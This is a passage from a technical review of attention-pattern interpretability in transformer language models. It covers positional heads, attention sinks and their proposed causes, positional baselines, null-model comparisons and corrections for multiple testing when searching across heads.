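Here $M$ is $W_Q^T W_K$ with the rest of the normalisation folded in, and $b$ comes from a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query. The second fraction doesn't involve the destination's token or position, so a source that scores high on it does so in every row and makes a vertical stripe. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 don't add a constant to their queries, so their vertical stripes must have another cause. In the first fraction, the part with $p_i$ and $p_j$ compares positions and can make a diagonal stripe, while the part with $e_i$ and $e_j$ compares tokens, so its effect changes with the text.

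### Previous-token heads and local attention

A previous-token head puts most of its weight on the token just before the destination. The average of $A_{i,i-1}$ would measure this, but Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, used a score that catches other positional heads as well. For each cell of the pattern, they took the average weight $\bar{A}_{ij}$ over many sentences $x$ and measured how far single sentences strayed from it:

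$$V = \frac{\sum_{x,i,j} |A_{ij}(x) - \bar{A}_{ij}|}{2 \sum_{x,i,j} A_{ij}(x)}$$

A head whose attention doesn't depend on the tokens has the same pattern in every sentence and scores 0. The lowest score among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small was 0.004, for head 11 of layer 4, which attends to the previous token. Many other positional heads are in the first layers. Some attend to the current token, and one spreads its weight roughly evenly over all the tokens so far.

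Head 11 also ranked first when Vig and Belinkov measured how much of each head's attention links words in a direct grammatical relation, such as a verb and its subject. Its share was 42%, but a token in their sentences has a 42% chance of being in such a relation with its neighbour anyway. Judged by the grammatical score alone, the most mechanical head in the model would have seemed the most sensitive to syntax.

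Attention to nearby tokens can help put split words back together. GPT-2 splits "sapiens" into `sap` and `iens`. Kamoda and colleagues found that when the current token is `iens`, the token comparison in head 7 of the first layer scores `sap` and `Al` (as in "Aliens") highest among 50,257 possible tokens. Induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, also rely on heads that attend to the previous token.

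Attention that fades with distance can come from position alone. In the first layer of GPT-2, the part of the score that depends only on the source's position rises roughly in a straight line along the text. Suppose it equals $cj$ after the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, and ignore the other terms. Then

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{cj}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{cm}} = \frac{e^{-c(i-j)}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{-c(i-m)}}$$

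The attention weight shrinks by a factor of $e^{-c}$ with each step back, even though the score has no distance term. In this account, the rate $c$ is a constant of the head. Under constrained belief updating, the rate depends on the process that generated the data. Because the decay is exponential in both accounts, an exponential fit in a single model can't distinguish them.

In real heads, attention scores depend on both the position terms and the comparison of tokens. On web text, the measured weights of head 7 at position 500 resemble those predicted from the position terms alone. The same prediction fails for head 1, because the comparison of tokens outweighs the position terms and favours copies of the current token. Some later models are designed to make attention fade with distance. The position-encoding scheme ALiBi, for example, lowers each score by an amount proportional to the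 distance between the two tokens.

Vig and Belinkov found that attention reaches furthest back in the deepest layers, though heads in the same layer differ widely. They excluded the first token from this measurement because it receives most of the attention in GPT-2 small, and counting it would have made many heads appear to attend far back.

### How common attention sinks are

On average, 57% of the attention in GPT-2 small went to the first token of the sentence, and in some heads the share exceeded 97%. Uniform attention over a sentence of average length, about 28 tokens, would have put 14% there. Vig and Belinkov called this null attention. In the same year, Clark and colleagues described a similar do-nothing pattern in BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trace the name "attention sink" to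 later work by Xiao and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues showed that a model that looks only at a sliding window of recent tokens must also keep the sink tokens to continue performing well.

The usual measure comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For each head, they average the first column of the pattern over a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i1}$$

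The sink rate is the share of heads for which $\alpha_1$ exceeds 0.3. Longer texts tend to give lower rates, so Gu and colleagues fix $T$ at 64. A head that attends evenly would score 0.07, well short of the threshold. They measured these sink rates:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
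| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The attention sink on the first token persists when the input is random tokens, so it can't depend on the text's meaning. When the input is one token repeated, the sink disappears in three of the four models. Those three encode position only through distances between tokens, and Gu and colleagues prove that identical tokens then have identical hidden states, so nothing distinguishes the first token from the rest. The fourth, GPT-2, adds a different learned vector at each position, which still distinguishes the repeated tokens.

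Even Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, has attention sinks. It is less clear whether sinks strengthen with size. Using a threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues found sinks in 46%, 73% and 78% of heads in the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 and saw a rise with size in only one of five model families. The different thresholds may explain some of this discrepancy, because almost every head in LLaMA3-8B already passes at 0.3, so the rate can hardly increase in larger models.

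Sinks are weak in the earliest layers. In Llama-2-7B, according to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), attention to the first token is low at first and then rises sharply at about layer 2. Sinks are also less pronounced in the middle layers of Llama 3.1. For diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes, *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that sinks shift or vanish between passes and that masking the strongest ones does little harm.

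### Why attention has to go somewhere

Xiao and colleagues proposed that attention sinks come from the softmax. Each row of attention weights must sum to one, so a head must assign weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. In their account, the first token receives this weight because every later position can attend to it.

For example, a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker that opens the text. Barbero and colleagues found that the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head changes the residual stream a lot when it attends to the apostrophe and very little when it attends to the marker.

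Softmax arithmetic also suggests why long texts need strong sinks. If $n$ other tokens all score 0, a sink with score $s$ receives $e^s/(e^s + n)$ of the attention weight. To hold 80% of the weight, it needs $s = \ln 4n$, which is 6.0 for 100 tokens and 9.0 for 2,000. A head must therefore be able to score one key far above all the others. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that sinks strengthened steadily as head size grew from 8 to 128 dimensions, and attributes this to the extra room for separating the sink's key from the others.

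If the row sum is the cause, then removing it should remove the sink. Gu and colleagues tried this on small models trained from scratch, with about 60 million parameters apart from the embeddings:

| Attention design | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra learned key, value fixed at zero | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Softmax with an extra learned value only | 17.5% | 3.73 |
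| Sigmoid, rows rescaled to sum to one | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, no rescaling | 0.4% | 3.70 |

A sigmoid turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so all the weights in an attention row can be close to zero. The last two rows of the table are the best evidence for the softmax explanation, because they differ only in whether the weights must sum to one. The result holds at a billion parameters, where the sink rate fell from 45.1% to 2.5% and the loss rose from 3.07 to 3.10.

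The extra learned key $k^*$ works as a purpose-built sink:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{q_i \cdot k^*/\sqrt{d_k}} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Attention on $k^*$ contributes nothing to the output, and the weights on real tokens now sum to less than one. In this model, 73.3% of heads put a sink on the learned key. Gu and colleagues then fixed the key's value vector at a nonzero value. As they made that vector longer, sinks moved off the learned key, and at the longest setting 25.9% of heads had a sink on the first token again. The sink evidently has to be somewhere that adds little to the output, which doesn't follow from the row-sum argument alone.

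*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) describes another way for a head to contribute almost nothing. The model multiplies the head's output by a gate that depends on the current token and is often close to zero. Models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sink.

### Sinks as protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose that silent heads help limit over-mixing, in which the vectors at different positions could become nearly alike after many layers of mixing information between tokens. They derive an upper limit on how much a small change to one token can alter the final vector at another position. To calculate this limit, they multiply the attention weights along each route between the two positions through the layers, add up these products, and multiply the sum by a constant. With one head per layer and 80% of its weight on the first token,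 a step between two other tokens has a weight of at most 0.2, so a route with three such steps adds at most 0.008 to the sum.

A lower upper limit on influence doesn't guarantee less influence, so the researchers also ran Gemma 7B on texts that differed in one word, such as "greatest" and "best". Without the opening marker, the change spread much further through the model. They then trained models of about 120 million parameters on different context lengths. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much stronger at longer lengths. Both the over-mixing and softmax accounts predict this result, the softmax account because a longer text contains more irrelevant tokens for the sink to outweigh.

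Deleting the opening marker is a crude way to test whether a model needs its attention sink. In one model trained only on text with the marker, deletion cut the sink rate from 90.8% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of that increase may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing sink. In a model trained without a fixed marker, the sink formed on whatever token came first, and the model performed just as well.

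They go further and argue that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) also claims they are necessary, for tasks where a trigger decides what the model should do. The gated and sigmoid models limit any such claim to plain softmax attention. These models don't refute the over-mixing account, because a closed gate or a row of near-zero weights also stops tokens from mixing. A deep model that performs well with no sinks and with heads that stay active throughout would be evidence against that account.

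### Similar sinks, different mechanisms

Neither explanation covers how a model singles out the first token. Training data affects which position it singles out. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink moved to the second position. When they put a fixed token in the second or third position, the sink moved to that token. When they limited attention to a sliding window, the sink stayed on the first token of the whole text rather than moving to the start of the window.

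From about layer 2 of LLaMA3-8B, the first token's residual stream has a far larger norm than any other token's. Its keys have unusually small norms, but it receives so much attention because they point in nearly the same direction as most queries. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that such extreme activations appear within a single layer and then keep a stable direction. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* treats the jump in norm as a trigger for the sink because the two appear together. The jump can't be a general requirement for sinks, since the models with an extra learned key had strong sinks and no extreme activations.

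GPT-2's attention sink forms by a different mechanism. Kamoda and colleagues found that the first position's embedding has an exceptionally large spread. The position's raw score is negative, and dividing it by this large spread brings it close to zero, above the scores of other positions. In some first-layer heads, the sink fades as the text grows because the scores of nearby tokens overtake the first position's. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that other models have sinks despite lacking one or another of the components GPT-2 uses, and concludes that no universal mechanism exists. A theory that explains the sink in one model therefore may not explain it in others.

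Full stops and line breaks can also act as sinks, though which ones do varies between models. The sink rate misses them because it counts only the first column, and they have no fixed position. Vig and Belinkov's measure for parts of speech, the share of a head's attention that goes to a given class of token, would suit them better. That share has to be compared with how common the class is, since even a head that attends evenly to all tokens gives some attention to commas. The cause of these sinks is less settled than for those at the first token. Full stops might only absorb surplus attention, or earlier layers might have gathered information about the sentence there. Both explanations have also been proposed for sinks in image transformers, and *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) warns that sinks that look alike may come from different computations.

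### Sixty-seven models compared

If nearly all models share one column, they may agree about the others too. In October 2026, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared 67 open models, from 0.27 to 117 billion parameters, on 850 documents. For each head and each source token $j$ in a text of $n$ tokens, they computed

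$$m_j = \frac{1}{n}\, \lVert W_O v_j \rVert \sum_{i} A_{ij}$$

A head's score for a token is the average attention the token receives, multiplied by the length of the vector the head writes from it. Summing the scores across heads gives one number per token. The researchers then removed the effect of position in the document and compared how the tokens rank in each model.

On average, a model's ranking correlated at 0.87 with the consensus of the others. Its correlation with the consensus for a different document was only 0.02, so the agreement depends on the text. Punctuation doesn't explain the agreement, because deleting it raised the correlation slightly. The way a model divides its total attention among heads at different depths was almost the same from one half of the documents to the other (0.99), but correlated at only 0.37 between models of different architectures. A head's position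 in GPT-2 small, such as head 11 of layer 4, therefore doesn't identify an equivalent head in Llama.

None of this measures how strong attention sinks are, because the sink's short value vector shrinks its contribution, the correction for position removes what first tokens have in common, and ranking discards the size of the weights. So a theory could match the 0.87 and still be wrong about the largest column in most heads.

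An attention pattern could also match a theory's prediction for reasons unrelated to attention. Maiorca and colleagues measured how strongly each token influences the outputs of four Mamba models, which have no attention. This influence correlated with the transformers' shared ranking at between 0.42 and 0.47, compared with 0.50 for the one transformer measured the same way. In all these models, influence also fades slowly with distance. Some patterns that seem specific to attention may therefore reflect which words help to predict the next one.

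### When a theory may leave the sink out

If a theory predicts that attention falls by a factor of 0.55 per token, the first token should receive less than one ten-millionth of the weight at position 30. A head that puts 80% of its weight there contradicts the theory. Even with a looser threshold of 0.3, sinks occur in 77% of heads in GPT2-XL and 99% in LLaMA3-8B. The theory is therefore false for most heads in these models unless it is restricted in advance to specific heads or positions.

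Leaving out the first column can be legitimate when testing how weights fall off among the remaining tokens of a row. The softmax makes the ratio of two weights in a row $A_{ij}/A_{ik} = e^{s_{ij} - s_{ik}}$, however much attention the sink receives. Comparisons down a column do depend on the sink, because each row is normalized separately. Suppose the sink receives 60% of the attention in one row and 80% in the next. The other tokens then share 40% and 20%, so every weight among them halves even if their scores stay the same. A researcher testing the column rule from constrained belief updating could mistake this for decay.

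Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one removes that artefact, but it can hide how little a head contributes. The head's output depends on the original weights, so if 98% of its attention goes to the sink, the other 2% may decay exactly as predicted while the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Vig and Belinkov guarded against this in one measurement by also dropping positions that gave over 90% of their attention to the first token. Excluding attention to the first token also affected another of their results. The share of attention coming from each part of speech looked uniform in the early layers largely because heads there give the first token little attention, so the exclusion removed almost nothing.

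As with the first two positions in Mess3, the reason for excluding a position can't come from the fit. One acceptable reason for excluding the first token is that attending to it lets a head do nothing. This can be checked, because the head should then write little from that position. A short value vector there isn't enough evidence, since the Mess3 models also have one at the first position, and the theory says it still carries information. Sinks on punctuation are the easiest to abuse because they have no fixed position, so a researcher could call any token that spoils the curve a sink. Identifying the sinks on separate texts, by a stated threshold, prevents this.

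A test that excludes whole heads should report how many remain. In a model like LLaMA3-8B, dropping every head with a sink rate score above 0.3 would leave about ten of the 1,024 heads. A theory of those ten heads may be useful, but it wouldn't explain attention in the model as a whole.

The claim that sinks merely hide the predicted decay can be tested by comparing two language models trained on the same long texts, one with ordinary softmax attention and one with gated attention. If the claim is right, the decay should appear in the gated model with every position included. If it doesn't, sinks don't explain why the decay is missing from the softmax model. Models with short contexts are unsuitable for this test because they may lack sinks whether or not the theory is right.

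## Comparing a match with chance and with simpler explanations

If attention in a gated model does fade with distance, the result still needs a comparison, because attention can appear to fade in a head that has no mechanism for it. A head with uniform attention, which favours early tokens on average, is one example. In a ten-token text, its average weight on the token at position $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=j}^{10} \frac{1}{i}$$

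which is 29% for the first token and 1% for the last. Sorted by distance, the same weights average 0.29 on the current token, 0.21 on the previous one, 0.18 on the one before that, and 0.10 at distance nine. Short distances occur in the early rows, where few tokens share the weight, and this pulls their averages up. A theory that attention decays would therefore find some support in this head.

Correlations can be just as misleading. Suppose a theory predicts that attention along each row is multiplied by 0.55 with every step back. Over all 100 cells of the ten-token table, this predicted pattern has a correlation of 0.79 with uniform attention. Part of the agreement comes from the zeros above the diagonal, which the causal mask forces on both patterns. Leaving them out only lowers the correlation to 0.70, because both patterns have large weights in the short early rows and smaller ones further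 down. The agreement disappears only after subtracting $1/i$ from every remaining cell of row $i$, which makes the uniform pattern zero everywhere.

### Systems that lack the mechanism

A null model is a comparison system that lacks the claimed mechanism. The researcher analyses it by exactly the same method as the trained model, and the score it gets shows how much of the match needs no such mechanism. Different comparisons rule out different explanations:

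| Comparison | What it keeps | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, random weights | The causal mask, the softmax, the number of heads and the method of analysis | The architecture or the method produces the match by itself |
| Trained model, shuffled tokens | The trained weights and the set of tokens | The match depends only on position, or on which tokens occur |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The architecture and the early part of training | The match comes from early learning, before the model acquires the ability in question |
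| Positional baseline | The average attention at each distance | Distance alone explains the match |

The researcher can shuffle a text's tokens and score the resulting attention pattern against the positions the theory predicted for the original text. A head that still attends to those positions isn't responding to word order. Attention sinks behave this way, as Gu and colleagues found with random tokens. A lower score is harder to interpret, because shuffled text is unlike anything in the training data and a head might attend to the first token just because the text is unfamiliar. A less disruptive control leaves the texts unchanged and scores each one's attention pattern against the prediction for another text of the same length.

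Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, help only if the developers released them, as they did for the Pythia models but not for GPT-2. Checkpoints are most useful when the claimed ability appears late in training. If a head already attends to the predicted bracket while the model still closes brackets at random, the pattern isn't sufficient for the ability.

### Subtracting position before looking for content

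The positional baseline can be computed from the trained model itself. For each distance $d$, let $\bar{A}_d$ be the head's average attention to the token $d$ places back, over many texts. What the head adds in a particular text $x$ is then

$$R_{ij}(x) = A_{ij}(x) - \bar{A}_{i-j}$$

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.30 to a matching bracket two tokens back and 0.20 to one six tokens back, and its average weights at those distances are 0.25 and 0.04. Subtracting the averages leaves 0.05 and 0.16, so the smaller weight is better evidence that the head responds to brackets. Studies of models trained on artificial grammars use the same subtraction.

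The formula has a flaw in short texts. For the uniform head, the average weight at distance one is 0.21, but the actual weight there is 0.50 in the second row and 0.10 in the tenth. Subtracting the average leaves +0.29 and −0.11, which are easy to mistake for responses to the text. Subtracting the average for the same cell, $\bar{A}_{ij}$, fixes this and leaves exactly zero for a uniform head. Vig and Belinkov used the same average to score positional heads. The averages should come from separate texts, or each text will contribute to its own baseline.

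Subtracting the average attention at each distance can also remove too much. If nearly every bracket in the test set closes two tokens later, a head that matches brackets will have a high average at distance two, and its differences from that average will be small. The test set therefore needs matching brackets at many distances. Even then, a large difference shows only that the head responds to the text. Testing whether the model needs that response requires an intervention, such as replacing the head's attention weights with constants.

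### Syntax heads against a fixed offset

Three studies from 2019 compared attention heads with a simple positional rule at finding grammatical partners. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues) examined the 144 heads of the base version of BERT. It took the word that a head attends to most as the head's guess at the current word's grammatical partner. It compared these guesses with a fixed offset, a rule such as "always guess the next word", and chose the best offset separately for each grammatical relation. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues) did much the same with the large version, which has 384 heads. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues) studied translation models with 48 heads in the part that reads the source sentence. The table gives the accuracy of the best head and the best offset,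 in per cent. The translation figures are for the English–Russian model trained on the WMT collection, in whichever direction (verb to object or object to verb, for example) scored higher.

| Relation | BERT, base | BERT, large | Translation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and direct object | 86.8 / 40.0 | 86.4 / 40.5 | 78 / 41 |
| Verb and subject | 58.5 / 45.5 | 60.7 / 40.4 | 52 / 35 |
| Noun and adjective | 75.6 / 68.3 | 84.0 / 78.7 | 82 / 72 |

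The heads for adjectives are about as accurate as those for direct objects, but a fixed offset, which ignores the words themselves, achieves most of the accuracy on adjectives. The contrast is sharper for some of the other relations that Clark and colleagues tested. Their best head for verb particles, such as the "up" in "give up", is right 99.1% of the time, but a fixed offset is right 91.4% of the time. For nouns that modify other nouns, the head scores 70.4% and the offset 70.2%. Their best head for clauses that complete a verb is right only 48.8% of the time, but the offset scores just 12.4%, so this head is much stronger evidence than the verb-particle head that attention follows grammar.

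Some relations need a baseline other than a fixed offset. Clark and colleagues tested whether heads link a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention of it. Their best head scored 65%, compared with 27% for choosing the nearest other mention and 52% for choosing the nearest one with the same main word, but a short sequence of hand-written rules reached 69%.

Voita and colleagues called a head syntactic only if its accuracy was at least 10% above that of always guessing the most frequent relative position. This rule excludes the best head for attending from nouns to adjectives, which scored 74% against a baseline of 72%. None of the studies supports a claim that one head parses whole sentences. Htut and colleagues found no head that did, and the best single head in BERT-base found 34.5% of all grammatical links, compared with 26.3% for always guessing the next word.

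Later work still commonly uses distance as a baseline. For example, *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) includes one that predicts grammatical distance from the number of words between two positions, plus a little noise. Researchers have more recently asked whether a head that outperforms its fixed-offset baseline affects the model's predictions. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) took four heads in GPT-2 small that pass Voita and colleagues' test for verbs and their subjects. In sentences such as "The woman by the window is", they forced these heads to attend from the verb only to "window". They scored the model's next-word preferences on a scale where 1 is the preference when "woman" is the only noun and 0 is the preference when "window" is the only noun. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated "woman" as the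 subject.

That fall needs a comparison too, since forcing any four heads to attend to the wrong noun might have some effect. Timkey and Linzen made the same changes to 500 random sets of four other heads. They had decided to credit the syntax heads with a special influence only if the random sets had the larger effect in fewer than 5% of resampled comparisons. The syntax heads failed this test when the effect was measured on pairs of continuations that fit one noun or the other (12.3%), but passed when it was measured on the whole distribution of next words (3.5%). The study used 48 sentences of a single type, so it does not settle the question for other constructions, but it shows that beating a positional baseline does not guarantee influence.

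### The dead salmon test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised) reproduces the mistake with a language model. It runs BERT with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews, averages the vectors for each sentence at each layer, and tests for correlations between the main directions of variation in these averages and whether the review was positive. Several correlations have a p-value below 0.05, although the network has learned nothing. A simple classifier trained on the same vectors also predicts the sentiment with some success.

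The revised paper acknowledges that this is the easy case, because a correction for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations. The classifier is a harder case. A random network still passes on some information about its input words, so the classifier's success in reading sentiment from it is not a statistical accident. The only error is to present that success as evidence that the network computes sentiment.

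*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an explanation can fail, all of which can arise with attention patterns:

- Estimation error: the result varies with the random seed, the data or the settings, or it depends on an uncorrected search. A head that matches brackets in one training run may not do so in the next.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a researcher fits a smooth decay to a head that attends only to even distances.
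- Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well. An exponential decay in one model could come from position terms or from belief updating.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: the researcher measures one thing and asserts another, for instance by reporting where a head attends as proof of what the model uses it for.

Ordinary statistical care deals with estimation error, and null models deal with much of the mismatch. The paper regards non-identifiability as the deepest problem, and neither method solves it, because two theories that predict the same attention pattern will beat a random network by the same margin.

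The proposed test works as follows. Choose a score $T$, such as the share of closing brackets from which a head attends most to the right opener. Compute it for the trained model, then for $B$ null models. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If three of 100 null models do at least as well as the trained one, $\hat{p} = 4/101$, or about 0.04. The 1 added to both the numerator and the denominator counts the trained model as a member of the group. If the trained model were another draw from the null family, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ models, where $B$ is the number of null models, so $\hat{p}$ would be 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time. This holds for any $B$, but $\hat{p}$ cannot be less than $1/(B+1)$, so a small $B$ limits how strong the result can look.

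The paper applied the test to classifiers trained on BERT's activations. Every layer of the trained model predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because the test measures only how much training adds. Even random layers preserve a word's identity, which is a good predictor of its part of speech.

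### Searching through 144 heads

BERT-base and GPT-2 small each have 144 attention heads. If a researcher tests every head in one of these models at the 5% level and none has the claimed property, about seven will pass by chance, since $144 \times 0.05 = 7.2$.

The usual safeguard is to limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of even one false positive among all the tests. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that this rate can grow rapidly when each test has its own 5% threshold. The Bonferroni correction controls it by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For 144 heads, each p-value must be at most $0.05/144 \approx 0.00035$. With $B$ null models, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so no head can pass with fewer than 2,879 null models, however well it matches. Running thousands of random networks is feasible for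 a small model, but not if each one has to be trained.

Comparing the trained model's best head with the best head of each null model takes less compute. The researcher searches all 144 heads of every null model, keeps the highest score from each, and puts these scores into the formula. No further correction is needed because the trained model and the null models are searched in the same way. Nineteen null models are enough for a p-value of 0.05, and 99 for 0.01.

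Suppose heads in the null models score 22% on average with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best trained head scores 35%, which is 3.25 standard deviations above the null mean. If null scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, a single null head has a probability of about 0.0006 of scoring at least this high. But if the heads are independent, about 8% of null models will have at least one head that does. The p-value for the search is therefore about 0.08, which is above the 5% threshold.

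The method can miss a real effect when some heads score highly in every null model. Those heads set the highest null scores, so a real effect in a head that usually scores lower may never exceed them. Measuring each head's score in standard deviations from its own null average, before taking the highest, makes the heads more comparable.

The null models must repeat every choice made in the real search, including any between layers, directions of attention or ways of scoring. For each relation, Clark and colleagues tried 144 heads in two directions, for a total of 288 scores. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a thorough version of this procedure. Each null trial uses the same shortlist sizes, search budget and stopping rule as the real search, with evaluation on separate data. If none of 99 trials reaches the observed score, $\hat{p}$ is 0.01. This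 estimate is imprecise, because the 95% interval for the true rate at which null trials would reach that score extends to about 3.7%. As the paper says of its own test, rejecting the null doesn't show that the selected mechanism is the only one.

### Size, fresh texts and fair rivals

A difference with a small p-value can still be small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an experiment on Pythia-160m in which a linear probe predicts the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activations. By the final layers, the trained model beat versions with random layers by about 25 standard deviations, measured by the spread among the randomised versions. But the paper describes the trained layers' improvement as slight, and the probe already explained about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings, before the first layer.

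The opposite can happen when the null models vary a lot or are few. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares the internal geometry of language models with recordings of brain activity. On one set of recordings, models trained on stories scored 0.057 higher than random networks and 0.053 higher than models trained on code. After correction for twelve tests, the p-value was 0.145 for the comparison with random networks and below 0.000001 for the comparison with code models. The differences were almost the same size, but only the second was significant because the estimate of the first was far less certain. Reporting the difference from random networks with its interval, 0.022 to 0.092 before correction, is more informative than reporting only whether it was significant.

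A related mistake is to count how often a method beats the typical null result. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares ranges of layers chosen by its method with random ranges of the same width. In a batch of seven models, the chosen range beat the typical random range in 101 of 119 cases, but only 17 had a p-value below 0.05. The high count may reflect a real but modest advantage across the batch, but it doesn't justify a claim about any single case.

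If a researcher picks the best of 144 heads on fifty sentences, that head scored best partly because those sentences happened to suit it, so its score will tend to fall on new ones. The researcher should choose the head on one set of texts and report its score on another. Null models are still needed to measure luck in the weights. A random head is a fixed function of its input, so if its weights happen to favour matching brackets slightly, they will do so on the new texts too.

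Comparisons between theories also have to account for how many adjustable parameters each one has. A baseline with a separate free weight for every distance can reproduce any smooth decay, so it will do at least as well as a theory with one decay rate on the texts used for fitting, and that result alone isn't evidence against the theory. A fair comparison should use models with the same number of adjustable parameters, or score them all on data that wasn't used to fit any of them.

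Suppose a head gives weights of 0.30 and 0.165 at distances one and two. An exponential curve and a power law (a weight proportional to the distance raised to some power) can both fit these numbers exactly, since each has an adjustable starting value and rate. At distance eight, the exponential predicts 0.005 and the power law 0.050. Distinguishing them requires measuring the weight at longer distances such as this, because the two curves agree at distances one and two. Constrained belief updating has no adjustable rate, so if it fits as well as a curve that has one, it deserves more credit than the curve.

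### Stronger opponents than a random network

Critics of random-weight comparisons reply that almost anything can beat a random network. The 2019 results support them. Htut and colleagues ran their analysis on a randomly initialised BERT, whose best heads scored between 11% and 22% on all fifteen relations. On adjectives it reached 11.1%, so the trained model's 84.0% looks like a triumph until one recalls that a fixed offset scored 78.7%. Random weights usually produce scores close to zero and therefore nearly uniform attention, so a random network typically lacks even a previous-token head. (The fixed offset isn't always stronger. For adverbial clauses, which are often far from the verb, it scored 10.2% and the random network 13.3%.)

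Clark and colleagues found the same gap when they trained a small parser on the attention of all the heads combined, with word vectors as an extra input. The parser linked 77% of words correctly using the trained model's attention, and 30% using attention from a BERT with trained embeddings but otherwise random weights. A parser given word vectors and distances but no attention reached 58%. The trained model's attention thus adds 47 points over the random-weight baseline and 19 over the stronger baseline without attention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges the general point, calling the removal of dead-salmon results a low bar.

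A stronger null model keeps everything a rival explanation relies on and removes only what the theory adds. The Pythia experiment on places randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, so that information already in the embeddings couldn't be credited to the layers. Timkey and Linzen took their comparison heads from the same trained model, so the syntax heads had to outperform other trained heads.

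When a test removes something from a model, the control should remove just as much. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests whether a transformer's activations hold facts about the world beyond those in fixed word vectors. It subtracts the part of the activations that the word vectors predict, then compares the result with two controls. One removes a random part that accounts for the same amount of variation, to check whether any removal of this size would do equal damage. The other repeats the subtraction with word vectors assigned to the wrong items, to check whether the fitting procedure causes the effect.

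Models such as Geneformer treat genes as tokens, and some researchers read high attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested this with experiments that suppress one gene and record which others change. The score is the probability that a gene that changed ranks above one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Attention scored 0.704, far above guessing, but a plain correlation between the two genes' activity scored 0.703. The variance of the second gene, which doesn't depend on which gene was suppressed, scored 0.881.

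Variance predicts most of the answer here, as distance does for grammar, and both are properties of the target alone. Kendiukhov then tested whether attention improved on three such properties combined. The three together scored 0.895, and adding attention changed the score by −0.0004. With nearly 560,000 pairs of genes, the test had ample power to detect an improvement of 0.005.

Attention did better at recovering known regulatory links, scoring 0.76 in one analysis, but a null model that kept only each regulator's number of links scored 0.69. A search over layers found a small advantage for attention over correlation that remained significant after correction ($p = 0.017$), but it held in only 161 of 280 experiments and reversed when the experiments activated genes instead of suppressing them. The results vary by cell type. In one line of retinal cells, attention clearly beat correlation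 (0.747 to 0.658), but variance beat both (0.866).

For a theory that predicts a number, the closest comparison is with a model trained the same way on data for which the theory predicts a different number. A researcher could train twenty Mess3 models at $x = 0.15$, where constrained belief updating predicts a decay factor of 0.55, and twenty at $x = 0.25$, where it predicts 0.25, and score all of them against 0.55. Both groups have the same architecture, tokens and amount of training, so they share whatever attention pattern comes from learning to predict Mess3 in general. If the models trained at $x = 0.25$ come as close to 0.55 as those trained at $x = 0.15$, the match is no evidence for the theory, even if all forty models score better than a random network.

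## Averaging over heads, layers, distances and models

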